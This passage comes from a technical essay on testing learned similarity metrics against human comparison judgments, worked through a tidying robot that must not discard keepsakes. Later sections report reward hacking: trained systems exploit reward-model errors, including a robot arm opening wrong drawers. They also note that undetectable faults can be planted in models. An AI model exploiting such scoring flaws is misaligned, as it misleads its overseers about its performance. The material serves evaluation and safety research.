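| Rating | Scores the similarity of two items, say from 0 to 10 | A size, on the judge's own scale |
| Triplet comparison | Says whether A is more like B or C | One comparison |
| Odd-one-out | Picks the least similar of three items | Two comparisons |
| Two of eight | Picks the two items most like a given one | At least 12 comparisons |
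| Arrangement | Places items nearer together the more alike they are | A distance for every pair |

Ratings show how large a difference is, but one judge's 6 may be another's 8. Dondera notes that pair judgments are noisier than triplet judgments and lack context. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) scored 491 vision models against more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. Scores based on the rank order of the ratings and scores based on triplets had a correlation of 0.992, so triplets seem to lose very little information about order. A score that also used the sizes of the differences was more closely related to how well the models did on later tasks, so the sizes seem to carry some extra information, even though the judges had no reference pairs to fix the scale.

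An odd-one-out answer gives two comparisons because the remaining pair must be closer than either pair that includes the odd one. The format treats all three items alike, so it cannot reveal an asymmetry like the one between throwing the letters out and fetching them back.

Showing people more pictures at once makes each comparison cheaper. In *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, Roads and Love (2020) showed people a picture surrounded by eight others and asked for the two most similar to it. Each answer implies that the person judged both chosen pictures closer than any of the other six, which gives 12 comparisons, and the order of the two choices gives a thirteenth. The median trial took 8.3 seconds. At their rate of about $8 an hour, with roughly 300 trials per hour, the dataset's 384,277 trials would cost roughly $10,000. To catch careless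 judges, Roads and Love included a mirror image of the central picture in four of every 50 trials and discarded sessions in which the judge too often failed to pick it.

They also had a program choose the trials whose answers would be most informative about the embedding. This is an efficient way to collect training data, but the chosen trials are a poor basis for estimating an agreement score because they are not a random sample of the domain.

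Having people arrange items by similarity gives the most data per judge. In *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, participants placed pictures in a circular arena on a screen, and repeated this with different numbers of pictures until their arrangements were consistent enough. Arranging twenty pictures gives 190 distances at once, although a flat arena can show only two dimensions per arrangement. The results also show how each person sorted the items, which an average over all the judges can hide. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* describes one participant whose arrangement differed from the others' and who reported sorting the objects by shape instead of by category.

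The robot's owners could use a simpler method: placing pairs of photographs, each showing a room before and after a change, along a line from "fine" to "unforgivable". Placing thirty pairs gives 435 comparisons and a rough measure of how bad the owners consider each change. They can then mark the point beyond which they would refuse a change, a threshold that comparisons alone can't provide.

### Similarity questions about a robot's behaviour

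Similarity questions may also bring out features that people care about but have not named. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed people three motions of a robot arm and asked which two were most alike. Two motions can follow different paths and still count as alike because both keep a mug close to the table and far from a laptop. The method trains an embedding on the answers using a hinge-shaped loss like FaceNet's. It applies the loss twice per answer, because either motion in the similar pair can serve as the anchor. The robot then uses this embedding to learn what a particular person prefers.

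Bobu and colleagues chose the four features that mattered in their simulations, such as the arm's distance from the table, and could therefore measure how well an embedding predicted them. With up to 1,000 answers, the similarity-trained embedding predicted these features better than embeddings trained on preferences or without human input. With 100 answers, it gave no advantage in learning preferences on the more complex of their two simulated robots.

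Ten people then answered 100 similarity questions each. An embedding trained on all their answers was about twice as good as a random one at predicting the two relevant features. It also helped the robot learn the preferences of someone whose similarity answers were not used to train it. But Bobu and colleagues had explained both features in advance, and they admit they had almost "engineered" what the participants attended to. So the study is better evidence that people can convey features they already know about through comparisons than that comparisons will uncover features nobody has mentioned. Some participants also struggled to weigh one feature against the other, and some judged the same motions differently from different viewpoints.

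The robot's owners could still use the idea as a check. If they keep grouping the loss of the letters with a broken vase, although the photographs look nothing alike, the metric must represent something the two changes have in common, perhaps that both are irreversible.

### Calculating the noise ceiling

Suppose every judge gives the majority answer to a two-choice question 83% of the time, independently of the other judges. Two judges agree if both give the majority answer or both give the minority answer:

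0.83² + 0.17² = 0.6889 + 0.0289 ≈ 0.72

A metric that always gives the majority answer matches a single judgment 83% of the time. No metric can do better, because any other answer would match less often. The best possible metric therefore agrees with a judge more often than a second judge does, because it adds no noise of its own.

It therefore matters what a published ceiling measures. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a ceiling of 83% for a standard two-choice test with distorted image patches, and describes it as human consistency. If judges give the majority answer 83% of the time, the ceiling is 83%. But if 83% is how often two judges agree with each other, and all the questions are equally hard, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.83, where p is the probability that a judge gives the majority answer. This gives p ≈ 0.91, so a metric could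 reach 91%.

The ceiling also rises if the metric has to match a panel's majority verdict instead of a single judge's. The majority of five judges like those above would pick the true majority answer about 96% of the time, so that is the best score a metric could get. A sixth judge would match the same panel only about 81% of the time.

In practice nobody knows the true majority answer, and estimating it from a few judgments makes the ceiling look too high, because the most common answer among so few is often common by luck. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* reports four judgments for each of 1,218 triplets. All four agreed on 47% of the triplets, three of the four agreed on 36%, and the judges split evenly on 17%. The average share of the most common answer is then 0.47 + 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.17 × 0.5, or about 82%. But if four people answered by tossing coins, the same calculation would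 give 69%, although the true ceiling would be 50%.

The rate at which two judges agree does not have this bias. If they agree on a share *a* of two-choice questions, the ceiling lies between *a* and (1 + √(2*a* − 1))/2. It is at the upper end when all questions are equally hard, and at the lower end when judges are unanimous on some questions and evenly split on the rest. For the wood samples, *a* is about 70%, so the ceiling is between about 70% and 82%. Having more judges answer a subset of the questions would narrow this range.

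The lowest meaningful score also needs checking. Guessing among three options gives 33%, but *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that a model that always picks the same position can do better if people's answers are unevenly spread across positions. On one odd-one-out test of objects, this strategy scored 39%, and several small models followed it. The robot's owners should likewise compare their metric with a crude one, such as the number of pixels that changed.

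### How many comparisons are enough?

An agreement score *p* from *n* independent comparisons has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the robot's 82% on 500 comparisons this is 1.7 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from about 79% to 85%. Halving the range takes four times as many comparisons.

The owners may care less about this average than about how often the metric makes a mistake that neither of them would make. To measure that, they need questions with settled answers, such as those that both owners answered in the same way on two occasions. Otherwise their own inconsistency would show up as errors by the metric. If the metric's error rate on such questions is *e*, it has a chance of (1 − *e*)ⁿ of getting through *n* independent, randomly chosen questions without an error. For 3,000 questions, this chance falls to 5% when

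(1 − *e*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *e* ≈ 0.001

If the metric makes no errors in 3,000 comparisons, the owners can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.1%. In general, if there are no errors in *n* trials, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, which is 0.16% here.

The same calculation works for decisions to accept or refuse a plan. If the robot checks 20 plans a day, an error rate of 0.1% means one wrong decision every 50 days on average. Even this weak guarantee takes 50 hours of human judgment, if 3,000 questions are each answered once after a minute's consideration.

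The bound also depends heavily on the answers being independent. Suppose 30 judges answer 100 questions each. If the metric agrees with some judges more than others, its results with the same judge are correlated, and the hundredth answer from that judge adds less information than the first. A standard rough correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per judge and ρ is the correlation between results from the same judge. Even if ρ is only 0.05, the 3,000 answers carry about as much information as 504 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. If the judges are just the two owners, the results are weak evidence about anyone else, however many questions the owners answer.

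Repeated items can be a bigger problem. Fifty changes make 1,225 pairs, so the owners could easily ask 3,000 questions about the same 50 changes. If the metric handles all of them correctly, the owners have still seen it succeed on only 50 changes. Treating those as a random sample of the changes the robot might make gives an upper bound of about 6% on the share the metric would get wrong. It would be better to photograph many more changes and ask fewer questions about each.

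### Scores against their ceilings

The best-known large test uses THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. On each trial, a person picks the odd one out of three objects. The first release of the data had labels for 1.46 million triplets, or 0.14% of the roughly 1.06 billion possible. This small sample is more useful than it sounds, because each object appears in about 2,400 of the labelled triplets and each pair of objects in two or three. A model that described every object with 49 numbers predicted 64.6% of people's choices, against a ceiling of about 69%.

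*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* describes the expansion to 4.70 million judgments, or 0.44% of the possible triplets. Overall accuracy did not improve, but predictions of similarity *within* a category, such as animals or vehicles, improved on seven of eight existing datasets. Enough judgments to distinguish a giraffe from a kettle may therefore be too few to distinguish one giraffe from another. The robot needs the finer kind of distinction because it has to tell old letters from old advertising.

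The same work found that people gave the same answer 86% of the time when they saw a triplet again, although the ceiling set by disagreement between people was only about 68%. The repeats came just 16 to 20 trials later, so some people may have remembered their answers. Even so, much of the apparent noise is probably stable differences between people. A metric fitted to one owner could then score higher than one fitted to both, which is another reason to report the owners' results separately.

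*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google DeepMind, used THINGS to change how vision models represent objects. The researchers started with SigLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, which matched 44.24% of people's odd-one-out choices. They left the network unchanged and trained only a linear transformation of its embeddings, which raised the score to 61.7%. Guessing would score 33.3% and their ceiling was 66.67%, so the model went from about a third of the possible gain over guessing to about 85% of it.

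Muttenthaler and colleagues used the adjusted model to answer ten million odd-one-out questions about pictures from ImageNet, a much larger collection than THINGS, and trained other large models on its answers. Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that THINGS has too few pictures to train these models directly on its human judgments, because large models overfit to them and lose much of what they had learned.

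The researchers collected new judgments from 473 people, with five people answering each triplet. The triplets showed three unrelated categories, three items of one category, or two items of one category and one of another. An ordinary image classifier's scores show why it helps to separate these types. The largest version tested scored 93.67% on triplets with two items of one category, which is close to or above human performance. But the unadjusted models scored only between 36% and 57% on triplets of unrelated categories. Lampinen and Greff give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely on background and texture.

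After training, the models scored 66% to 69% on the unrelated categories, compared with 61.92% for people, but this does not show that they capture human judgment better than people do. Muttenthaler and colleagues scored each model against the most common of five answers, but scored each person against the most common answer of the other four. A steady metric scores higher than an individual judge on such a test for the reason already given. The trained models were also less certain on the questions that people took longer to answer, which is more telling than their scores. These correlations were about 0.5 on the unrelated categories, compared with less than 0.2 before training.

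Training on human judgments can also bring video models closer to people. Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, collected 49,484 odd-one-out judgments on 250 short videos of two people interacting. They kept 50 of the videos out of training. Their best model explained 17.2% of the variance in human similarity judgments of those 50 videos, or 81% of the 21.3% ceiling. However, that ceiling is low, and only 368 of the collected triplets consisted entirely of test videos.

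Some of the remaining disagreement may be impossible to remove with a metric that gives each pair one fixed number. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) rearranged Roads and Love's data into odd-one-out questions with a further picture as context. One question showed a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, with a deer as the context. People picked the canoe as the odd one out, but a model with fixed similarities picked the dog. Letting the similarities depend on the context raised accuracy by up to 15%. The ceiling for the robot's metric will be easier to reach if the owners always judge changes in the same context, the room as they left it.

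### Does agreement predict anything useful?

A high agreement score leaves open which rule the metric follows, but it might still predict how well a system will do on other tasks. Sucholutsky and Griffiths began with a theory about this. They imagined a teacher who describes a new object to a learner through triplet comparisons. If the learner's own sense of similarity reverses a share ε of these comparisons, each one conveys

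1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of information. Compared with a perfectly matched learner, one who agrees with the teacher 95% of the time needs about 1.4 times as many comparisons, and one who agrees 83% of the time needs about 2.9 times as many. At 50% agreement the comparisons convey nothing. Below 50% they become useful again, because a learner who is nearly always wrong can reverse every answer. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship between agreement and learning.

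Among the 491 vision models, those with the highest agreement did best at learning new categories from a few examples, and those with the lowest agreement did better than those in the middle. The pattern was similar for photographs that most image classifiers get wrong. On one measure of agreement, the five models that agreed most with people classified 60% of these photographs correctly, compared with 10% for the five in the middle and 31% for the five that agreed least.

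This fits the theory less well than it seems to. In the theory, the bottom of the U is at 50% agreement, but in the analysis it is at the average agreement of the models tested. These two points are the same only if the average model agrees with people about half the time. Otherwise, the least human-like models must be doing well for some other reason, perhaps because they have learned useful features that people don't use.

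The relationship is also limited in strength and range. Agreement accounted for about 20% of the variance in learning from a single example. The link was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which least resembled the photographs used to measure agreement. Good agreement on one kind of image is thus some reason to expect good performance on similar images, and less reason to expect it on very different ones.

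Muttenthaler and colleagues provide better evidence of cause and effect, because they changed how closely the models agreed with people and then looked at what else changed. Learning from one example per category improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy on the hard photographs rose for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

None of these tasks involves what people value. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) comes closer to the robot's situation. Its learning agent chose among short descriptions of actions, and after each choice it received a score based on human judgments of how moral the action was. It made 1,000 choices, each from ten actions drawn from a set of 50. The agent used a fixed table of similarities, taken from a language model, to guess the scores of actions it had not tried.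 After losing points for stealing sweets, for instance, it should avoid other kinds of theft without trying them. Wynn and colleagues counted how many bad actions each agent took while learning.

Agents whose similarities were closer to people's learned faster and took fewer bad actions. This held for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. In an earlier simulation, the best agent's similarities came directly from the moral scores it had to learn, so its success was almost guaranteed. The experiments with human judgments are more informative, although a more capable language model might match people's similarities and support better learning for separate reasons. Under the simplifying assumptions of the paper's mathematical analysis, errors in the similarity between familiar and new actions do more harm than equal errors among familiar ones.

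The robot's owners could run a small version of this experiment in simulation, so that nothing is actually thrown out. They would tell the robot that throwing out a photograph album was wrong, then check whether it still proposes to throw out the letters.

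## What agreement on comparisons leaves undetermined

Even if the robot's metric matches the owners' answers as often as the noise ceiling allows, the sizes of its distances could be wrong. It could also be wrong about changes that nobody asked about, or it could have learned the owners' mistakes along with their preferences. Because the robot searches through many plans before it acts, it could find the few that the metric wrongly scores as harmless.

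### Order does not fix size

Suppose two metrics each place four versions of the living room on a line. One puts the original room at 0, the room with straightened cushions at 0.1, the room without the letters at 1.0, and the room with both changes at 1.1. The other puts them at 0, 0.1, 1001.0 and 1001.1. The example comes from *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (Ellenberg and Jain, 2019), which moves one of two clusters 1,000 units away without changing any triplet comparison.

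| Pair of versions | First metric | Second metric |
|---|---|---|
| Original, cushions straightened | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Letters gone, both changes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cushions straightened, letters gone | 0.9 | 1000.9 |
| Original, letters gone | 1.0 | 1001.0 |
| Cushions straightened, both changes | 1.0 | 1001.0 |
| Original, both changes | 1.1 | 1001.1 |

Both columns rise in the same order, so the metrics agree on all 12 triplet comparisons among the four versions and on every question that compares one pair with another. Such questions can't distinguish the two metrics, however many judges answer them. But with a threshold of 5, every change is allowed under the first metric, while throwing out the letters is forbidden under the second.

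The owners could fix the first metric by lowering its threshold to 0.5 once they have said which changes they refuse, but one threshold may still not suit the whole house. Suppose a metric puts three versions of the living room at positions 0, 1 and 3, and three versions of the kitchen at 1000, 1001 and 1003. Stretching the kitchen tenfold, to 1000, 1010 and 1030, changes no triplet comparison, because every version of either room keeps the same neighbours in the same order. But a threshold of 5 permits every change within either room before the stretch, and no change within the kitchen after it. The owners can detect the stretch only by comparing a change in one room with a change in the other, such as whether emptying the spice rack is a bigger change than moving the armchair. Placing all the changes on one line from "fine" to "unforgivable" makes them do this.

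Ellenberg and Jain make a similar point with words for colours and animals. People will reliably say that "red" is more like "blue" than like "bird". An embedding also has to place "bird" some number of times farther from "red" than "blue" is, perhaps ten, but nobody's answers support that number.

Comparisons reveal much more when the items leave no gaps. Kleindessner and von Luxburg proved in 2014 that comparisons between all pairs of items determine the items' positions in the limit of ever more items, up to rotation or reflection, shift and scale. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, extended this to triplet comparisons. The theorem assumes that:

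- the items are points in a space with a known number of dimensions, and the answers follow straight-line distance;
- the answers cover every triplet and contain no errors;
- the items come to fill a bounded, connected, open region, so that every spot in it eventually has items as close by as one likes.

The two clusters violate the last assumption because the region they occupy is in two pieces.

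On a line, it is fairly easy to see why the theorem holds. An item lies between two others if it is closer to each of them than they are to each other, so comparisons put all the items in order. Call the two ends 0 and 1. Any item closer to 1 than to 0 lies past the midpoint, so the first such item must be near ½. The same reasoning within each half locates the quarters, then the eighths, and so on. Gaps between items introduce a small error at each step. If no spot on the line is farther than α from an item, Ellenberg and Jain show that any arrangement with the same comparisons matches the true one, after a suitable shift and change of scale, to within

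2α(log₂(1/α) + 3/2)

With 501 evenly spaced items, α is 0.001 and the bound is about 0.023, or 2% of the line's length. With 51 items, the bound is 0.16.

Filling a space with many dimensions takes far more items. If n items are placed at random in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the gaps between them are typically of order n^(−1/d). For 1,000 items in 50 dimensions this is about 0.87, nearly the length of a side, so the theorem gives the owners very little assurance about a real embedding.

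Comparisons between densely spread items leave the scale undetermined in ordinary space, but they can determine it on a sphere. Systems like FaceNet put every embedding on a sphere by scaling it to length 1. Coda and Arias-Castro (2026) proved in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* that if the space has at least three dimensions and the points fill some open patch of the sphere, comparisons fix the points in the limit up to rotation or reflection. The sphere's curvature sets the scale, much as the angles of a triangle on a globe depend on its size. In two dimensions a patch is not enough, because halving all the angles between points on half a circle leaves every comparison unchanged. The theorem also assumes that the items belong on a sphere, and choosing a sphere because it makes training easier is no evidence that it fits the owners' concerns.

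### How many answers are enough to predict the rest

The owners cannot answer every possible question, because 1,000 items form about 498.5 million triplets. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning* (Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues, 2023) works out how many randomly chosen answers a system needs to predict the rest with a given error rate. For n items, the number is of order n² for an arbitrary distance function and of order nd for an embedding in d dimensions, with d smaller than n. With 1,000 items and 50 dimensions, that means 1,000,000 answers in the first case and 50,000 in the second. These figures leave out constant factors, so they show how the number of answers grows rather than exactly how many are needed. At a minute per answer, 50,000 answers would take about 830 hours.

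The saving is possible because an embedding has only nd coordinates, and each answer gives the sign of a quadratic expression in those coordinates. There are 2^m conceivable sets of answers to m questions, but by a theorem from algebraic geometry, at most (8em/nd)^(nd) of them can come from an embedding, where e is about 2.718. Once m passes about 7.3nd, or about 366,000 questions in this case, 2^m exceeds this bound. By that point, if not earlier, some sets of answers are impossible, so the answers to some questions constrain the answers to others.

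If some embedding fits all the answers, the number of answers needed to reach an error rate of ε grows roughly as 1/ε. If none does, the number grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is now the error beyond that of the best possible embedding. People contradict themselves, so the owners should expect the second case, in which cutting ε from 10% to 1% takes about 100 times as many answers. Alon and colleagues found that questions comparing two separate pairs need no more answers than triplets do, to within a constant factor. The owners can therefore compare kitchen changes with living-room changes without collecting many more answers.

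These bounds all concern predicting comparisons, and a metric that predicts every comparison correctly can still get the sizes of the distances wrong, as the two clusters show. The bounds also apply only when future questions come from the same source as the training questions, which won't be true if the robot meets a kind of change that nobody thought to ask about.

### Equal scores, different rules

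Suppose a metric scores each change as a·v + b·l, where v is how visible the change is and l is how much the owners would feel the loss. In the rooms used for testing, v and l happen to be equal for every change, so only the sum a + b affects the score. A metric with a = 1 and b = 0 measures only visibility, and one with a = 0 and b = 1 measures only loss, but they give the same distance in every test. For throwing out the letters, v might be 0.5 and l might be 7. With a threshold of 4.1, a system using the first metric would throw them out, and one using the second would keep them.

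In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Which model it returns then depends on arbitrary details, such as the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training.

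One of their experiments used a learned similarity score. They trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions differed only in their random seeds, and the scores of every version had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. D'Amour and colleagues then checked whether each version put "a doctor is walking" closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and by how much. They repeated this for other professions and compared the results with the actual share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation was about 0.3 for some versions and 0.7 for others. (This shows how consistently a version followed the employment figures, but not how strongly they affected its scores.)

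Choosing the version with the best agreement score would hardly have helped, because the rank correlation between agreement with people and reliance on gender was only 0.21, with a 95% interval that reached down to zero.

The same thing happened with images. Fifty classifiers that differed only in their random seeds averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. In another test, two models for detecting eye disease were almost equally well calibrated on the four camera types in their training data but differed markedly on a fifth. The robot's owners could run into the same problem if they replaced its camera.

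Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading data. Some skin-cancer classifiers, for instance, learned to rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions, and retraining on the same photographs would probably produce the same fault. When the data don't determine what a model learns, retraining can produce a different fault each time, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next. If the robot's manufacturer retrains the metric, the owners need to test it again, even if the data and the code have not changed.

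In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) deliberately produced such differences. They trained several models together on the same data and penalised any two for responding to the same small changes in the input, which pushed them to rely on different features. Three models that answered questions about pictures gave identical answers to most of the training and validation questions while relying on different parts of the picture. Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, performance on familiar data cannot identify the best model for unfamiliar data. More data of the same kind would not help, so the owners need judgments of changes for which v and l differ, such as a new tablecloth, which is conspicuous but harmless, or a missing envelope, which is hard to notice but harmful.

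### When the judges make mistakes

The owners' answers depend on the metric they intend and on any mistakes they make in applying it. Suppose they compare photographs and say that the room without the box of letters is closer to the original than the room with straightened cushions. They may not care about the letters, or they may not have noticed that the box is gone.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, analysed the same problem for preferences. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions, so the person's behaviour is p(R). Even an observer who knows this behaviour perfectly cannot work out R, because any R can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward function.

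The argument carries over to similarity if d, the intended metric, takes the place of R, and a judging process takes the place of the planner. If some distance function fits all the answers, at least three explanations are available:

- The judges never make mistakes, and d is the distance function that fits.
- The judges pay no attention to d, which could be anything.
- The judges always make mistakes. When someone asks which of two items is more like a third, they pick the one that is less like it, and d is the reverse of what their answers suggest.

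A reversed metric can still satisfy all three metric axioms. This happens if no original distance is above 5 and we subtract each distance between different rooms from 10, which changes 3.82 for the cushions to 6.18 and 4.4 for the letters to 5.6.

The last two explanations seem contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that, for preferences, such explanations can't be rejected for being complicated. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates a planner and a reward function, and reversing both adds almost nothing to that length. One of the simplest explanations is that people want to do exactly what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments, that a realistic account needs a long program because it must specify when each human bias occurs and how strong it is. Their proof also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, which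 nobody has managed to define.

Even if all the explanations predict the same answers, it matters which one is right, because the robot acts on its distances, and a metric and its reverse would have it do opposite things. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post on the paper, says this would not matter in physics, since theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful for prediction.

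The problem is less serious when the metric is only meant to match people's judgment, as with the quality of a compressed photograph. But the robot's owners can easily be wrong about how much they would mind a change.

The owners could collect better data by judging each pair of photographs at a glance and then again after someone tells them what was in the box. If the two answers differ, nothing in the data identifies which one is the mistake. The owners may have overlooked something the first time, or the explanation may have made them sentimental about papers they would never have missed. To decide, they need what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, here an assumption about what counts as a mistake. The owners could say which answer they stand by, but using that answer assumes that their verdict is reliable, and people's assessments of their own values can change with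 the order of the questions.

*Metric Learning in an RKHS* (Tatli, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts a limit on the error of a metric learned from noisy triplets by assuming that the answers are independent and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each judge has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority of 101 judges will be right about 98% of the time. But if the photographs make the loss of the letters so hard to see that each judge has only a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and adding judges will make the wrong answer look more certain.

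A stronger assumption specifies how the chance of a mistake depends on the distances. Lohaus, Hennig and von Luxburg (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings*, describe two such models. If x is the distance to the closer item and y the distance to the farther one, the probability that a judge picks the closer item is

- e^(−x²) / (e^(−x²) + e^(−y²)) in stochastic triplet embedding;
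- y² / (x² + y²) in the crowd kernel model, leaving out a small constant.

Under either model, how often judges disagree gives information about the sizes of the distances that their order does not. But the same answers imply different sizes depending on the assumed model of judges' mistakes. If judges pick the closer item 83% of the time and x is 4, then y is about 4.2 under the first model and 8.8 under the second.

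Lohaus and colleagues also estimate an embedding's uncertainty by fitting it many times to random subsets of the answers and measuring how much the distances vary. They warn that such estimates "cannot account for systematic model bias". An embedding can therefore have very low estimated uncertainty even if it relies on the wrong model of human error.

For the robot, the most defensible assumption is probably the one the owners have already made, that considered answers override quick ones. The owners could also include questions whose answers they already know, such as whether they would rather lose a wedding album or a newspaper, and measure how often the photographs mislead them. This helps if they make similar mistakes on the other questions, which is a further assumption. They should write these assumptions down along with the respect and the domain, because they cannot tell from an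 agreement score based on the same judgments whether the assumptions are false.

### Searching for a good plan finds the errors

An agreement score measures how well the metric does on randomly chosen questions, but the robot does not choose its plans at random. Suppose the metric wrongly scores 0.1% of plans as harmless, which is about the highest rate consistent with 3,000 error-free comparisons. If the robot considers N independent plans, the chance that at least one is wrongly scored as harmless is 1 − 0.999^N.

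| Plans considered | Chance of including a misjudged plan | Average number of misjudged plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

The robot may consider such a plan without choosing it. If the ten misjudged plans are no tidier than thousands of good ones, it will probably choose a good one. But throwing things out makes a room tidier, so a misjudged plan that discards the letters is likely to rank near the top. The plans may also not be independent. If the 10,000 are slight variations on 50, and all variations of a plan share its error, the chance that any of them is misjudged is only about 5%.

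To keep the chance of at least one error below 5% across 10,000 independent plans, the error rate must be about 0.0005% or less. Showing this by random testing would take about 585,000 comparisons with no errors. Theorists have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant faults in it that no feasible amount of querying will reveal.

Ordinary small errors also cause trouble. Suppose the plans' true distances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the metric adds an independent error with the same spread and an average of zero. If the robot chooses the plan with the smallest learned distance out of 10,000, that distance will on average be 2.7 below the true one. The metric doesn't underestimate change on average across all the plans, but choosing the smallest learned distance favors plans for which it does.

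AI researchers know this problem from *reward models*, which learn from human judgments to score an AI system's behaviour. Developers then train the system to get high scores. According to a statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), training against a reward model can go badly wrong even if the model is accurate on average over the comparisons people have made, because training can concentrate on cases that the model greatly overrates. Suppose one kind of behaviour accounts for 1 in 10,000 of the examples and the reward model overrates it by 10 points. This adds only 0.001 to the average error. If the trained system does nothing else, the average error becomes 10. Fluri and colleagues similarly showed in 2025 that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable result.

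Developers can look for this by scoring the trained system with a second reward model that they did not use in training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, treats the gap between the two scores as a measure of how far the system has exploited the first model's quirks. An error that both models share will not show up in the gap.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that two common checks miss. The checks are whether the reward model can tell successes from failures and whether the robot succeeds more often after training. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a reward model that scores attempts from camera images. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the rate at which the arm failed by opening a different drawer rose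 by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When they instead trained the arm on the simulator's record of whether it had completed the task, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

Robometer had looked reliable beforehand. Given one success and one failure from the arm before this training, it scored the success higher 85% of the time, which is in effect an agreement score. But most of the failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to tell from successes. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Wrong-drawer attempts made up about 17% of failures, and the rate for the other failures was about 91%, so the overall score was roughly 0.17 × 54% + 0.83 × 91% ≈ 85%.

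Training can produce more of both outcomes, as it did here, even when the reward model scores successes highest, because wrong-drawer failures can still score far above other failures. Training of this kind usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original behaviour. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original frequency of each outcome by e^(r/β), where r is the outcome's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%. Suppose successes score 0.6, wrong-drawer failures 0.55 and other failures 0.1 (these scores are invented), and β is 0.5. Successes rise from 17% to 31%, wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to 23%, and other failures fall from 69% to 46%.

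Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to make predictions before training. In a cube-stacking task, they predicted which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube more often. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two. The drawer problem also appeared on a real robot arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials. In the simulator, they largely removed the effect by scoring each attempt on altered images that showed every object not mentioned in the instruction in its original position.

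Errors of the same size can do very different amounts of harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts the errors of reward models by their effect on training. The best-known danger is a high score for a bad output. A mediocre score for a bad output can also do harm if the system initially produces that output more often than the best one, because training may get stuck on that output. An agreement score counts all these errors equally, including the harmless ones.

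The robot's owners can adapt the check that Luo and colleagues ran before training. The robot proposes a few hundred plans, and the owners sort the bad ones by what is wrong with them. They then compare the average distance for each kind of bad plan with the average for the plans that kind could replace. If plans that discard keepsakes get smaller distances than most other plans, a robot that searches for small distances will propose more of those plans, even if the metric gives everyday tidying the smallest distances.

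## Searching for inputs on which the metric fails

The robot's planning will eventually reach inputs on which the metric is wrong, so the owners should look for them first. *Adversarial probing* means searching for inputs on which the metric's output doesn't match people's judgments, instead of testing on a random sample. The search can target two kinds of error. In a *false gap*, the metric scores a pair as far apart although people see almost no difference, which could make the robot refuse to straighten a cushion. In a *false match*, the metric scores a pair as nearly identical although people see a large difference, which could let the robot throw out the letters.

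### False gaps

To find a false gap, the tester takes a photograph x and looks for a small change δ to its pixel values that moves the embedding as far as possible:

maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

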